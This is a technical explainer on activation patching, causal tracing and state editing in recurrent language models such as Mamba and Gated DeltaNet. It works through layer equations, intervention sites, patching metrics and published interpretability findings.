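# Activation patching, causal tracing and editing on the recurrent state of language models

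## The recurrent state and activation patching

A recurrent language model reads a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and stores information about what it has read in a recurrent state, an array of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Researchers use activation patching to find which internal values of a neural network cause a given output. They copy a value from one run into another and measure how the output changes. Causal tracing repeats this over many layers and token positions to find where a model recalls a fact. Editing changes a model's weights or state so that it gives a different answer.

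Researchers developed these methods on transformers, which keep a separate record of every token. Mamba is the best-known recurrent alternative. Gu and Dao (2023) reported in *Mamba* that their 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size on language modeling, and interpretability researchers soon began testing whether their tools worked on Mamba.

### Two ways to store the past

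In a transformer, every attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token and stores both in a cache, which grows with every token. When a later token arrives, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with every stored key, and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Gu and Dao argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

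At each token, a recurrent layer shrinks the numbers already in its state and adds new ones computed from that token. The amount of computation per token stays constant, but the layer can use only the information that the state retains. In a transformer, a researcher can overwrite the key and value of the seventh token and leave the other entries alone, but a recurrent state has no separate entry for that token because the contributions of all tokens are summed in the same array.

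### One Mamba layer, step by step

A Mamba model is a stack of layers of the same design. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream $r$, and every layer adds its output $o$ to that vector. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) both break the layer into its components in order to intervene on it. Their equations agree but use different notation, so this section uses a single notation for both. The sizes given are for Mamba-2.8b, the model Sharma and colleagues studied.

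The layer first rescales the residual stream to a standard size, which gives $\hat r_t$ for the token at position $t$. An input projection then expands this vector from 2,560 numbers to 5,120, one for each channel of the layer:

$$x_t = W_x \hat r_t$$

Next comes the short convolution. In each channel it takes a weighted sum of the current input and the three before it, with learned weights $w_0,\dots,w_3$ and a bias $b$. The result passes through SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies a number $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$:

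$$c_t = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(b + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot x_{t-j}\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication element by element. From $c_t$ the layer computes three quantities that control the state:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(W_\Delta c_t + b_\Delta), \qquad B_t = W_B c_t, \qquad C_t = W_C c_t$$

The step size $\Delta_t$ has one entry per channel, and softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps every entry positive. $B_t$ and $C_t$ have 16 entries each, and all channels share them. The token writes to the state along $B_t$, and the layer reads from it along $C_t$.

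Every channel $e$ has its own 16 numbers of state, $h_{t,e}$, and updates them as follows:

$$h_{t,e} = \exp(\Delta_{t,e} A_e) \odot h_{t-1,e} + \Delta_{t,e}\, B_t\, c_{t,e}$$

The first factor is the decay. $A_e$ holds 16 learned negative numbers, so the decay lies between 0 and 1 and the state cannot grow without limit. The last term is the write, which adds the current token's contribution. The step size controls both, so one token can leave a channel's state almost unchanged while another nearly replaces it. If an entry of $A_e$ is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value and multiplies the new input by 0.1, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and multiplies the new input by 2.

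The exponential comes from control theory, where a state-space model (SSM) describes a system that changes continuously in time. Danielle and Paulo's walk-through of Mamba on the Alignment Forum shows how the architecture turns such a system into discrete steps. The decay is the exact solution over an interval of length $\Delta$, and the write is a first-order approximation. Earlier SSMs used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ for every token. Gu and Dao argue that such models cannot select relevant tokens by their content, and give the example of a task that requires copying certain tokens scattered at irregular intervals among irrelevant ones. Mamba removes this limit by computing all three quantities from the input.

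The layer then reads from the state:

$$s_{t,e} = C_t^\top h_{t,e} + D_e\, c_{t,e}$$

The second term, with a learned number $D_e$ per channel, lets the current input reach the output without passing through the state. Meanwhile a parallel branch computes the output gate from the current position alone. The gate multiplies the SSM output element by element, and an output projection brings the product back to 2,560 numbers:

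$$g_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g \hat r_t), \qquad o_t = W_o\,(s_t \odot g_t), \qquad r_t^{\text{new}} = r_t + o_t$$

Of these steps, only the short convolution and the state update move information between token positions. Earlier work located factual recall in the feed-forward blocks of transformers. Mamba has no separate feed-forward block, so researchers looking for facts in it have no directly corresponding component to examine.

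### How large the state is

A configuration file on Hugging Face for a Mamba model of this size lists 64 layers, 5,120 channels and 16 state values per channel, so the whole state has 64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers. The convolutions also need their last three inputs, which adds another 983,040.

A transformer of similar size stores more numbers as the text gets longer. According to a copy of the Mamba README on GitHub, Mamba has twice as many layers as a comparable transformer because two Mamba layers replace one attention block and one feed-forward block. The fair comparison is therefore a transformer with 32 layers of width 2,560. With ordinary attention, every layer stores a key and a value for each token, each made up of 2,560 numbers, so the transformer stores 2 × 32 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers per token.

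| Tokens read | Transformer cache | Mamba state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 163,840,000 | 5,242,880 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 16,384,000,000 | 5,242,880 | 3,125 |

At two bytes per number, the state takes about 10 megabytes regardless of sequence length, while the cache takes 328 megabytes at 1,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes at 100,000. The two are the same size at 32 tokens. Many newer transformers let several attention heads share keys and values, which shrinks the cache by a constant factor, but it still grows with sequence length.

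### Matrix-valued states and the models that use them

Linear attention reaches a fixed-size state from another direction. Each token still produces a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, but the layer adds the outer product of key and value to a single matrix instead of storing the two vectors:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad s_t = h_t^\top q_t$$

The readout is the sum of all past values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored with it. When keys overlap, the readout mixes their values. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HydraHead* that this basic form also cannot discard old content, so interference builds up over long texts. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used successor, adds a decay and the delta rule, which corrects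 what the state already holds under a key before writing the new value. Mamba-2 also has a matrix state for each head, with one decay factor for the whole matrix.

Such layers are now common in large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 22, 2026, five of which contain recurrent layers. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 recurrent and 11 attention layers. The survey also lists Nemotron 3, from December 2025, as a mixture of Mamba and full attention.

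All five are hybrid models, and all eleven keep some form of attention over individual tokens. In a hybrid, information about an early token can reach a late one through the attention cache without passing through a recurrent state. This limits what one can infer about hybrids from experiments on a pure Mamba model.

### Three runs and two directions

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", which a language model continues with "basketball". Sharma and colleagues pair it with "Pelé professionally played", for which the answer is "soccer". Activation patching then needs three runs:

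- In the clean run, the model processes the Jordan prompt and the researcher stores its internal values.
- In the corrupted run, the model processes the Pelé prompt and the researcher records its output.
- In the patched run, the model processes the Pelé prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one internal value, say the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token of the name, with the value stored from the clean run.

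After the overwrite, the computation continues as usual, so everything that depends on the patched value changes too. If "basketball" becomes much more probable, the patched value carried information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest to map where that information is.

One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. The model then processes the Jordan prompt with a single value from the Pelé run, and one measures how much of the preference for "basketball" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the original value is necessary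 to maintain it.

Their hypothetical example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the clean output of the head or the word "Peace" alone does not recover the answer, because the neuron still lacks the other word. Only restoring the neuron's output recovers it. Corrupting one component at a time in the clean run, by contrast, identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because the completion needs all of them.

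Patching the neuron alone restores the answer because its stored value was computed from clean versions of everything before it. For the same reason, patching in a clean residual stream from a late layer at the last token restores almost any answer, so doing so gives little evidence about where the model retrieved the answer.

When either of two components can produce the answer alone, the advantage reverses. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other is intact. Real models contain partial backups like this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the effect lost by disabling a component, which made that component look less than a third as important as it was.

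The studies of Mamba patch in different directions. Sharma and colleagues put clean values into a corrupted run, while Ensign and Garriga-Alonso put corrupted values into a clean run, which many papers call resample ablation. If a layer stands out in only one of the studies, the results therefore do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Sharma and colleagues measure probability. Their indirect effect is the share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run that the patch restores:

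$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}}(a) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(a)}{p_{\text{clean}}(a) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the correct answer to the clean prompt. Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6.

The alternative uses logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, here "basketball" minus "soccer". The normalized logit difference is

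$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the two logits are 14 and 10 in the clean run, 10 and 14 in the corrupted run, and 13 and 11 in the patched run, the differences are 4, −4 and 2, and the score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patched model behaves as in the clean run, and a score of 0 means it behaves as in the corrupted run. The formula stays the same for patches in the opposite direction, but patching an important component then lowers the score from 1, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot one minus the score.

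They also replace the denominator with its absolute value to handle prompts that the model gets wrong. Suppose the difference is −1 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and a patch pushes it to −3, further toward the wrong answer. The plain formula gives (−3 − 1) / (−2) = 2, which looks like a large improvement, while the version with the absolute value gives (−3 − 1) / 2 = −2.

Measuring a patch's effect in probability rather than logits can change the findings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested both on transformers. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the correct name's logit. After corruption, that name's probability averaged only 0.03, so patching could lower it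 by at most 0.03, and the probability metric missed one of the two heads. The logit difference between the two names detected both heads, and it also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally.

Zhang and Nanda found that, on factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. They recommend the logit difference for this kind of work. The fact-tracing results for Mamba use probability, so they may exaggerate the sharpness of any peak at the last subject token.

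### Swapping a name or adding noise

The corrupted run can reuse the original prompt instead of a second one. When Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for GPT models in 2022, they added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. This method works for any prompt and needs no matching name, but the noisy vectors are unlike any the model received in training.

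Zhang and Nanda looked for evidence that this matters. In the task with John and Mary, certain heads of GPT-2 small copy the right name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads place an average attention weight of 0.58 on that name. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads kept the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise instead, the weight split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. They then restored the clean values of the earlier heads that steer the copying. The normalized logit difference recovered fully with swapped names, to 1.04, but reached only 0.49 with noise, evidently because the noise had damaged more than the information it was meant to remove.

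The results for factual recall also differed. On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was two to five times as high as the peak from swapped names. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are false, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave clearer results. The outcome also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

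All this evidence comes from transformers. Judging by the Mamba layer's equations, noise could do at least as much harm there, because the step size, $B$ and $C$ all depend on the input. A noised token would write a distorted value to the state, and it could also erase far more or far less of the earlier content than any real word would. A swapped name changes these quantities too, but within the range the model saw in training. Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects to avoid values outside the model's normal range.

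A second advantage of swapping is that researchers can choose which distinction to study. Jordan and Pelé are both athletes, and both prompts ask for a sport, so a patch between them reveals the components that distinguish one athlete from the other, but not those that determine that the answer is a sport. To find those, researchers would keep the name and change the relation, for example to the athlete's country of birth. Unlike noise, a second prompt also supplies the specific wrong answer needed to compute the logit difference.

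The drawback is that the two prompts have to line up token by token, so that the value at each position has a counterpart in the other run. Zhang and Nanda therefore replace names only with others of the same token length, and accept noise as a fallback when no such name exists.

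## Choosing where to intervene inside a recurrent layer

Once the two prompts line up token by token, a researcher still has to choose which value to copy from one run into the other. A Mamba layer offers about a dozen candidates. Changing some of them affects the layer's output at only one position, while changing others can affect it at every later position.

The table lists the sites in the order data passes through them, for a patch at position $t$ in one layer of the original Mamba. The third column covers only the patched layer. What that layer adds to the residual stream can spread further, because later layers have their own convolutions and states.

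| Site | What the patch changes directly | Where this layer's output can change | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream $r_t$ | The input of this layer and of all later layers | $t$ and later | Has the information reached this position by this depth? |
| Copy of $r_t$ for this layer only | $x_t$ and $g_t$ | $t$ and later | Does this layer use the information? |
| Convolution input $x_t$ | $c$ at positions $t$ to $t+3$ | $t$ and later | Does the layer use it through the convolution and SSM? |
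| One convolution tap, $w_j \odot x_{t-j}$ | $c_t$ | $t$ and later | Does the convolution bring it from a neighboring token? |
| Convolution output $c_t$ | $\Delta_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the content of the write | $t$ and later | At which position does it enter the SSM? |
| Step size $\Delta_t$ | The decay and the size of the write | $t$ and later | Does the answer depend on how strongly the layer stores this token? |
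| $B_t$ | The direction of the write | $t$ and later | Does it matter where in the state the content goes? |
| $C_t$ | The readout at $t$ | $t$ only | What does the layer look up at this token? |
| State $h_t$ | The readouts from $t$ onward | $t$ and later | Does the state carry the information past this point? |
| SSM output $s_t$ | $o_t$ | $t$ only | Does the layer retrieve the information at this token? |
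| Output gate $g_t$ | $o_t$ | $t$ only | Does the current token control what passes? |
| Layer output $o_t$ | The residual stream after this layer | $t$ only | Does the layer's contribution here matter? |

### The state and the SSM output

The choice between $h$ and $s$ matters most. Suppose a patch changes the state of one channel at position $t$ by $\delta$. The readout at $t$ changes by $C_t^\top \delta$. The layer carries the changed state forward, so the readout at a later position $u$ changes by $C_u^\top$ times what remains of $\delta$ after the intervening decays. A patch to $s_t$ is applied after the readout, so it changes $o_t$ but not the state $h_t$ that the layer carries to position $t+1$.

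Patching $s_t$ and patching the state can give very different results. Suppose a channel has two state numbers, and ignore the direct term $D$. At the end of the name, the layer writes 1 to the first number for Jordan and −1 for Pelé, and leaves the second at 0. If $C_t$ at the name is (0, 1), the readout there is 0 in both runs, so copying $s_t$ from one run to the other changes nothing. If $C_t$ at "played" is (1, 0) and 80% of the written value survives until then, copying the state at the name from the Jordan run into the Pelé run changes the readout at "played" from −0.8 to 0.8. A patch to $s_t$ at the name therefore cannot reveal the difference between the athletes, even though the layer stored it there.

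In the model's last layer, patching $s$ before the final token cannot affect the next-token prediction because no later layer can carry the change forward, but patching the state in that layer still can.

A patch to $s_t$ also carries over the effects of the other run's $C_t$ and direct term $D_e c_{t,e}$, which a state patch leaves out. After a state patch, the layer reads the new state with the $C_t$ of the run being patched. If the corrupted prompt requires a different relation, that $C_t$ may read the wrong part of the clean state, so a patch to $s$ at the last token could restore the answer where a patch to $h$ fails.

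In the best-known study of facts in Mamba, Sharma and colleagues patched the residual stream at single layers, and $s$, $g$ and $o$ in windows of ten layers at once. They did not patch the recurrent state. Their paper writes $h$ for the residual stream, so their first map is easy to mistake for a map of the state. Their results for $s$ show where layers read out information that matters for the answer. A layer could store a great deal about the athlete at the athlete's name even if patching $s$ there has a weak effect.

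Studies of other tasks did patch $h$. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched it for a task involving names, and *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) patched it for induction, where the model completes a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". If their findings differ from those on facts, the difference could therefore come from the site as well as from the task.

A state patch can affect many later positions, which makes its effect harder to attribute. If it changes a layer's output at twenty positions, later layers receive twenty changed inputs and update their own states. Wang and colleagues limited these indirect effects with path patching, in which the researcher holds selected activations at their clean values so that a change can travel only along the remaining paths. They studied a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters, patched the state just before the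 second "A" in each layer in turn, and held the SSM states of the other layers fixed. They then worked backward through the sites in the layer with the largest effect. They patched $c$ at each position to find when the information entered that state, and $x$ to find which tokens it came from.

State patches also require slower code. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) explains that many recurrent models, including Mamba-2, process text in chunks during training. These models compute all positions within a chunk in parallel and use the recurrence only between chunks. To patch $h$ inside a chunk, a researcher has to split the text at that point or run the layer one token at a time.

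### Output, gate and their product

Since $o_t = W_o(s_t \odot g_t)$, the effects of patching $s$ and $g$ separately need not add up to the effect of patching $o$. Suppose one channel has $s = 2$ and $g = 1$ in the clean run, and both are 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone leaves their product at 0. Restoring both gives 2, as does restoring their product through $o$. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found a strong effect of $o$ at the name without a comparable effect of $s$ or $g$.

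The layer computes the gate $g_t$ from the current position alone, but $g_t$ can still reflect earlier tokens because earlier layers may have moved information about them into $r_t$. An effect of $g$ therefore does not prove that the current word alone determines the outcome.

### One layer's input or the whole residual stream

The residual stream $r_t$ feeds both the layer and the skip connection around it, so overwriting $r_t$ before layer 20 of Mamba-2.8b changes the input to every layer from 20 to 64. If layer 10 retrieves a fact and layer 30 uses it, this overwrite could restore the answer even though layer 20 plays no part.

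Testing layer 20 itself requires patching a copy of its input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso clone the residual stream and change only the clone, so the original reaches the addition at the end of the layer unaltered. The patch then affects later layers only through a change in $o$. In code, this is easy to confuse with patching the original, because both versions can use the same named access point and differ by a single copying step.

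The copy also makes it possible to test the connection between two particular layers. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, so one can subtract layer $i$'s contribution from the input of a later layer $j$ and add the corrupted one:

$$\tilde r^{(j)}_t = r^{(j)}_t - o^{(i)}_t + o^{(i),\text{corrupted}}_t$$

Here $r^{(j)}_t$ is the value entering layer $j$. Only layer $j$ receives the altered input, while every other layer still gets layer $i$'s original output. The 48-layer model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied has 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 such pairs of layers.

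### The convolution and what lies behind it

The SSM takes its input from the short convolution, so corrupting $x$ also corrupts the SSM. An effect of $x$ therefore doesn't show that the convolution moved the information. The convolution might have only passed the current token through, while the state carried the information over longer distances.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use this dependence to disable both routes. They replace $x$ at every position with values from the corrupted run, which stops the layer from moving information specific to the clean prompt between tokens. The layer still moves information the two prompts share, and the output gate still receives its clean input.

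Patching the convolution's four taps (the terms it sums) one at a time shows whether an earlier layer or the convolution itself moved information between positions. Suppose information about a name first enters the state one position after the name. If an earlier layer moved it there, patching the current-token tap at that position should have an effect. If this layer's convolution fetched it, patching the previous-token tap should have an effect. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched each tap in layer 39 of Mamba-370m and found evidence that the convolution moves the information.

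They also found that the tap for the token three positions back was always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, so $x_t$ reached $c$ only at positions $t$ to $t+2$. Checking the learned weights before choosing positions can keep a researcher from patching a connection whose weight is zero.

### The step size, $B$ and $C$

Patching $c$ or $h$ changes what the state contains, while patching the step size $\Delta$ changes how strongly the layer stores the content it already has. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested this in *Beyond State Capacity* with a phonebook task. The prompt names a person, lists names with ten-digit numbers, then asks for that person's number. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on long phonebooks.

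The researchers ran 500 phonebooks in both versions, then copied $\Delta$ from the marked version into the unmarked one at the ten digits of the correct number in all layers. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version, and copying in the opposite direction lowered it to the level of the unmarked one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, with 56 layers and 128 heads per layer, this patch replaces 10 × 56 × 128 = 71,680 numbers, while the state of a single layer has 1,048,576.

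Both versions contain the same phone number, so the patch does not need to supply any missing digits. Its success is therefore good evidence that the unmarked run failed because it stored those digits too weakly. A state patch could also have restored the answer, but it would have copied the stored number itself along with any change in how strongly it was stored.

Yarden and colleagues also multiplied the existing step sizes at the ten digits by a constant. Raising them brought accuracy close to 100%, and lowering them brought it close to zero. Because this intervention requires knowing in advance which entry is correct, it shows what the layer could do with better step sizes but doesn't show how the model could find them. The paper calls the step size $\Delta$ the selection gate, which is different from the output gate $g$.

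A larger step size strengthens the write and also erases more of the earlier entries, and either effect might help. A researcher could separate them by replacing $\Delta$ in only one of the two terms of the state update.

Yarden and colleagues compared patching the step size with patching the layer's input at the same ten tokens, which changes $B$ and $C$ as well as the step size. As they extended the patches from the first layer to deeper ones, accuracy rose in much the same way for both sites, mostly in the early and middle layers. They conclude that poorly set step sizes are the main cause of the failures. The comparison supports this, but they did not patch $B$ or $C$ alone, so we don't know whether better values of $B$ or $C$ could compensate for poor step sizes.

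*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit for associative recall that shows most clearly what $B$ and $C$ do. Given "cat 6 dog 3 … dog", the model should answer "3". The convolution combines each token with the previous one, so at "3" the vector $c$ contains both "dog" and "3". $B$ at that position represents "dog" and determines where in the state the pair is stored. At the second "dog", $C$ represents "dog" and retrieves the pair stored under it.

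Patches to the three sites should therefore have different effects. Replacing $B$ at "3" with the vector for "fox" would leave the 3 in the state, but the model would retrieve it at a later "fox" rather than at a later "dog". Replacing $C$ at the second "dog" with the vector for "cat" would make the model answer "6". Changing the content of the write would change the value returned without affecting the lookup. These predictions hold for a simplified linear layer without decay or an output gate. In a full Mamba layer, other components may make the effects less distinct.

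### When a layer has no short convolution

In the original Mamba, $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ all come from the convolution's output. In Mamba-2 the step size comes directly from the layer's input, so a patch to $x$ or $c$ leaves it unchanged. The successor, Mamba-3, drops the short convolution altogether. In its place, Lahoti and colleagues add the previous token's contribution to the state update. For one channel, and leaving out a rotation described below, the rule is

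$$h_t = \lambda_t \Delta_t B_t x_t + \exp(\Delta_t A_t)\,\big[\,h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t B_{t-1} x_{t-1}\big]$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. The first term is the current token's write, and the decay in front of the bracket shrinks both the previous token's contribution and the old state. The layer also adds learned biases to $B$ and $C$. In models with 440 million parameters, this design reached a perplexity of 15.72 (lower is better). Adding the short convolution back gave 15.85, so the convolution was unnecessary. Without the biases and the previous-token term, perplexity was 16.68.

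The taps and the separate site $c$ disappear, and a patch to $x_t$ no longer changes $\Delta$, $B$ or $C$ in the same layer. However, a state patch becomes less complete, because each token now enters the state twice, at its own position and at the next one. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, $A$ is −1 and the step size is 0.5 at both positions, a token enters with weight 0.25. One step later, that weight has decayed to 0.15 and the second entry adds another 0.15. Replacing $h_t$ would therefore replace only half of the token's eventual contribution. To replace all of it, one must also patch the product $B_t x_t$ that the layer adds at the next step. The original Mamba has a similar gap, since its convolution still holds the last three inputs after a state patch.

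Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of numbers in the state by angles that depend on each token. For efficiency, it applies the accumulated rotations to $B$ and $C$ and leaves the stored state unrotated. If the clean and corrupted prompts have accumulated different rotations by position $t$, copying the stored array combines a state from one frame of reference with a $C$ from another. The equations imply that a researcher should convert the state to the receiving prompt's frame before copying it.

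Removing the convolution can also change where a model carries out a task. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports that Mamba implements induction through its short convolutions instead of its SSM, but can learn attention-like induction when trained without them on a hierarchical retrieval task. Results from convolution taps therefore give little guidance on where to patch a model without convolutions.

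Other recent designs keep the convolution. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) applies a separate convolution to each of the query, key and value. Yarden and colleagues report that no large open Mamba-3 models were yet available in October 2026, so they limited their experiments to Mamba-2. Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet-2 models also have separate feed-forward blocks, which give researchers an intervention site that the original Mamba lacks.

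Gated DeltaNet-2 splits the role of the step size among three sites: a vector that sets the decay, an erase gate that controls how much of the content stored under the current key the layer removes, and a write gate that selects which parts of the new value it adds. A researcher can patch each site separately to test whether a model lost a fact through general decay, through overwriting, or because it never stored the fact properly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that replacing the erase gate with its average across channels reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 71.4% on a test of retrieving an item hidden in 2,000 tokens. Averaging the write gate reduced it only to 84.6%, so the erase gate is the better first candidate for patching in a similar task.

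## How a change at one position reaches every later position

A patched value goes through the same decay, erasure and later writes as the rest of the state, so a patch at one position can change the layer's state at every later position. In Mamba, researchers can calculate the size of that change in advance, but only within the patched layer.

### The spread within one layer

Suppose a researcher replaces the state of one channel at position $p$ and lets the model process the rest of the prompt. Let $\delta_t$ be the state at position $t$ with the patch minus the state there without it. The prompt is the same in both cases and the patch cannot affect the layers below, so the layer receives the same inputs. Its step sizes and writes depend only on those inputs, so they are the same too. Subtracting one state update from the other cancels the writes and leaves, for every $t$ after $p$,

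$$\delta_t = \exp(\Delta_t A) \odot \delta_{t-1}$$

Repeating this step from $p$ to $t$ multiplies the original difference by all the decays in between:

$$\delta_t = \exp\Big(A \sum_{u=p+1}^{t} \Delta_u\Big) \odot \delta_p$$

The table shows how much of a difference of 1 remains in two state entries over four tokens with step sizes 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1. One entry has a decay rate of 1 ($A = -1$) and the other has a rate of 0.1 ($A = -0.1$).

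| Step size at this token | Sum of step sizes so far | Difference left, rate 1 | Difference left, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The third token alone removes most of the difference at rate 1, but less than a fifth of it at rate 0.1. The 16 numbers in a channel of the original Mamba can have different decay rates, so a patch changes direction over later tokens as its slowest-decaying entries come to dominate. Mamba-2 uses a single decay factor per head, which shrinks the difference but preserves its direction. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) write the Mamba-2 readout as a sum over earlier tokens. Each token's value is multiplied by the product of the later decays and by the match between its $B$ and the current $C$.

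The readout at $t$ changes by $C_t^\top \delta_t$. The output gate and the output projection then multiply this change by factors that the patch does not affect either. Doubling $\delta_p$ therefore doubles the change in the layer's output at every later position. This holds for a fixed prompt, but once the patch causes the model to generate a different word, the layer's inputs change from that word onward.

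A researcher can record the step sizes in an ordinary run and calculate how much of a patch will remain at the last token. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) uses the same cumulative product to analyze Mamba's limits on long texts, and argues that numerical stability requires the decay to stay slightly below 1 on average. With an average decay of 0.99, half of a difference remains after 69 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. With an average of 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens.

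Some channels retain information for a long time. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that these channels were concentrated in particular layers and that intervening on them significantly lowered recall of the first item in a sequence. It also found that replacing the zeros in layer 31's state before the first token with random numbers between 0 and 1 improved recall, mainly of items in the middle.

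### The convolution and the layers above

A state patch bypasses the short convolution of its own layer. A patch to the residual stream or to $x$ passes through the convolution and the nonlinear SiLU, and it changes the step size, $B$ and $C$ at up to four positions. The product of decays therefore no longer describes the result.

The same happens in every layer above a state patch. The patched layer changes its output at many positions, and the next layer rescales the altered residual stream and computes new writes, decays and readouts from it. Call the decay and write in this higher layer $a_t$ and $w_t$ without the patch, and $a'_t$ and $w'_t$ with it. The difference between its two states is then

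$$\delta_t = a'_t \odot \delta_{t-1} + (a'_t - a_t) \odot h_{t-1} + (w'_t - w_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the state without the patch. The first term carries forward the existing difference and the last is the change in the write. The middle term changes how much unrelated older content survives. If the patch raises a step size in the higher layer from 0.1 to 0.5, an entry with a decay rate of 1 retains 61% of its old content instead of 90%. A patch that concerns an athlete's name can in this way weaken something the layer stored long before the name.

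Doubling a patch therefore need not double its effect on the answer, and the effects of two patches need not add up. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, steered Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent model, by adding vectors to the residual stream, to the state, or to both. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, so adding a vector to the state as well has less further effect. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, report that in Mamba-3, an edit that succeeded on the state alone could fail when the residual stream was edited too.

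Wang and Reid also separate the two routes out of a layer. They use derivatives to estimate how a small change in the state affects the model's final residual stream. One version of the estimate counts only the path through the current readout, while the other adds the paths through the same layer's later states. Both include the effects of the layers above.

Derivatives describe small changes, whereas a patch is usually a large one. In *DELTATRACE*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead compare the actual values in two runs and trace the difference back through every operation. When both factors of a product change, their method divides the joint effect equally between them, so the contributions of all input tokens add up exactly to the measured change in the output score. The equal split is a convention, and another rule could divide the same total differently among the tokens. They tested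 the method on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, using two measures of how well the scores predict the effect of deleting tokens. It did better than an earlier attribution method on 12 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 9 by the other.

### Transformers, LSTMs and delta-rule layers

A patch in a transformer also reaches later positions. Overwriting the residual stream at token 7 before an attention layer changes that token's key and value, which every later token can read. The other tokens' keys and values in that layer stay the same, but the attention weights on them shift because the weights must sum to one. Restoring token 7's original key and value removes the patch's effect on the layer's output at all later positions. In the layers above, the keys and values of later tokens can change too.

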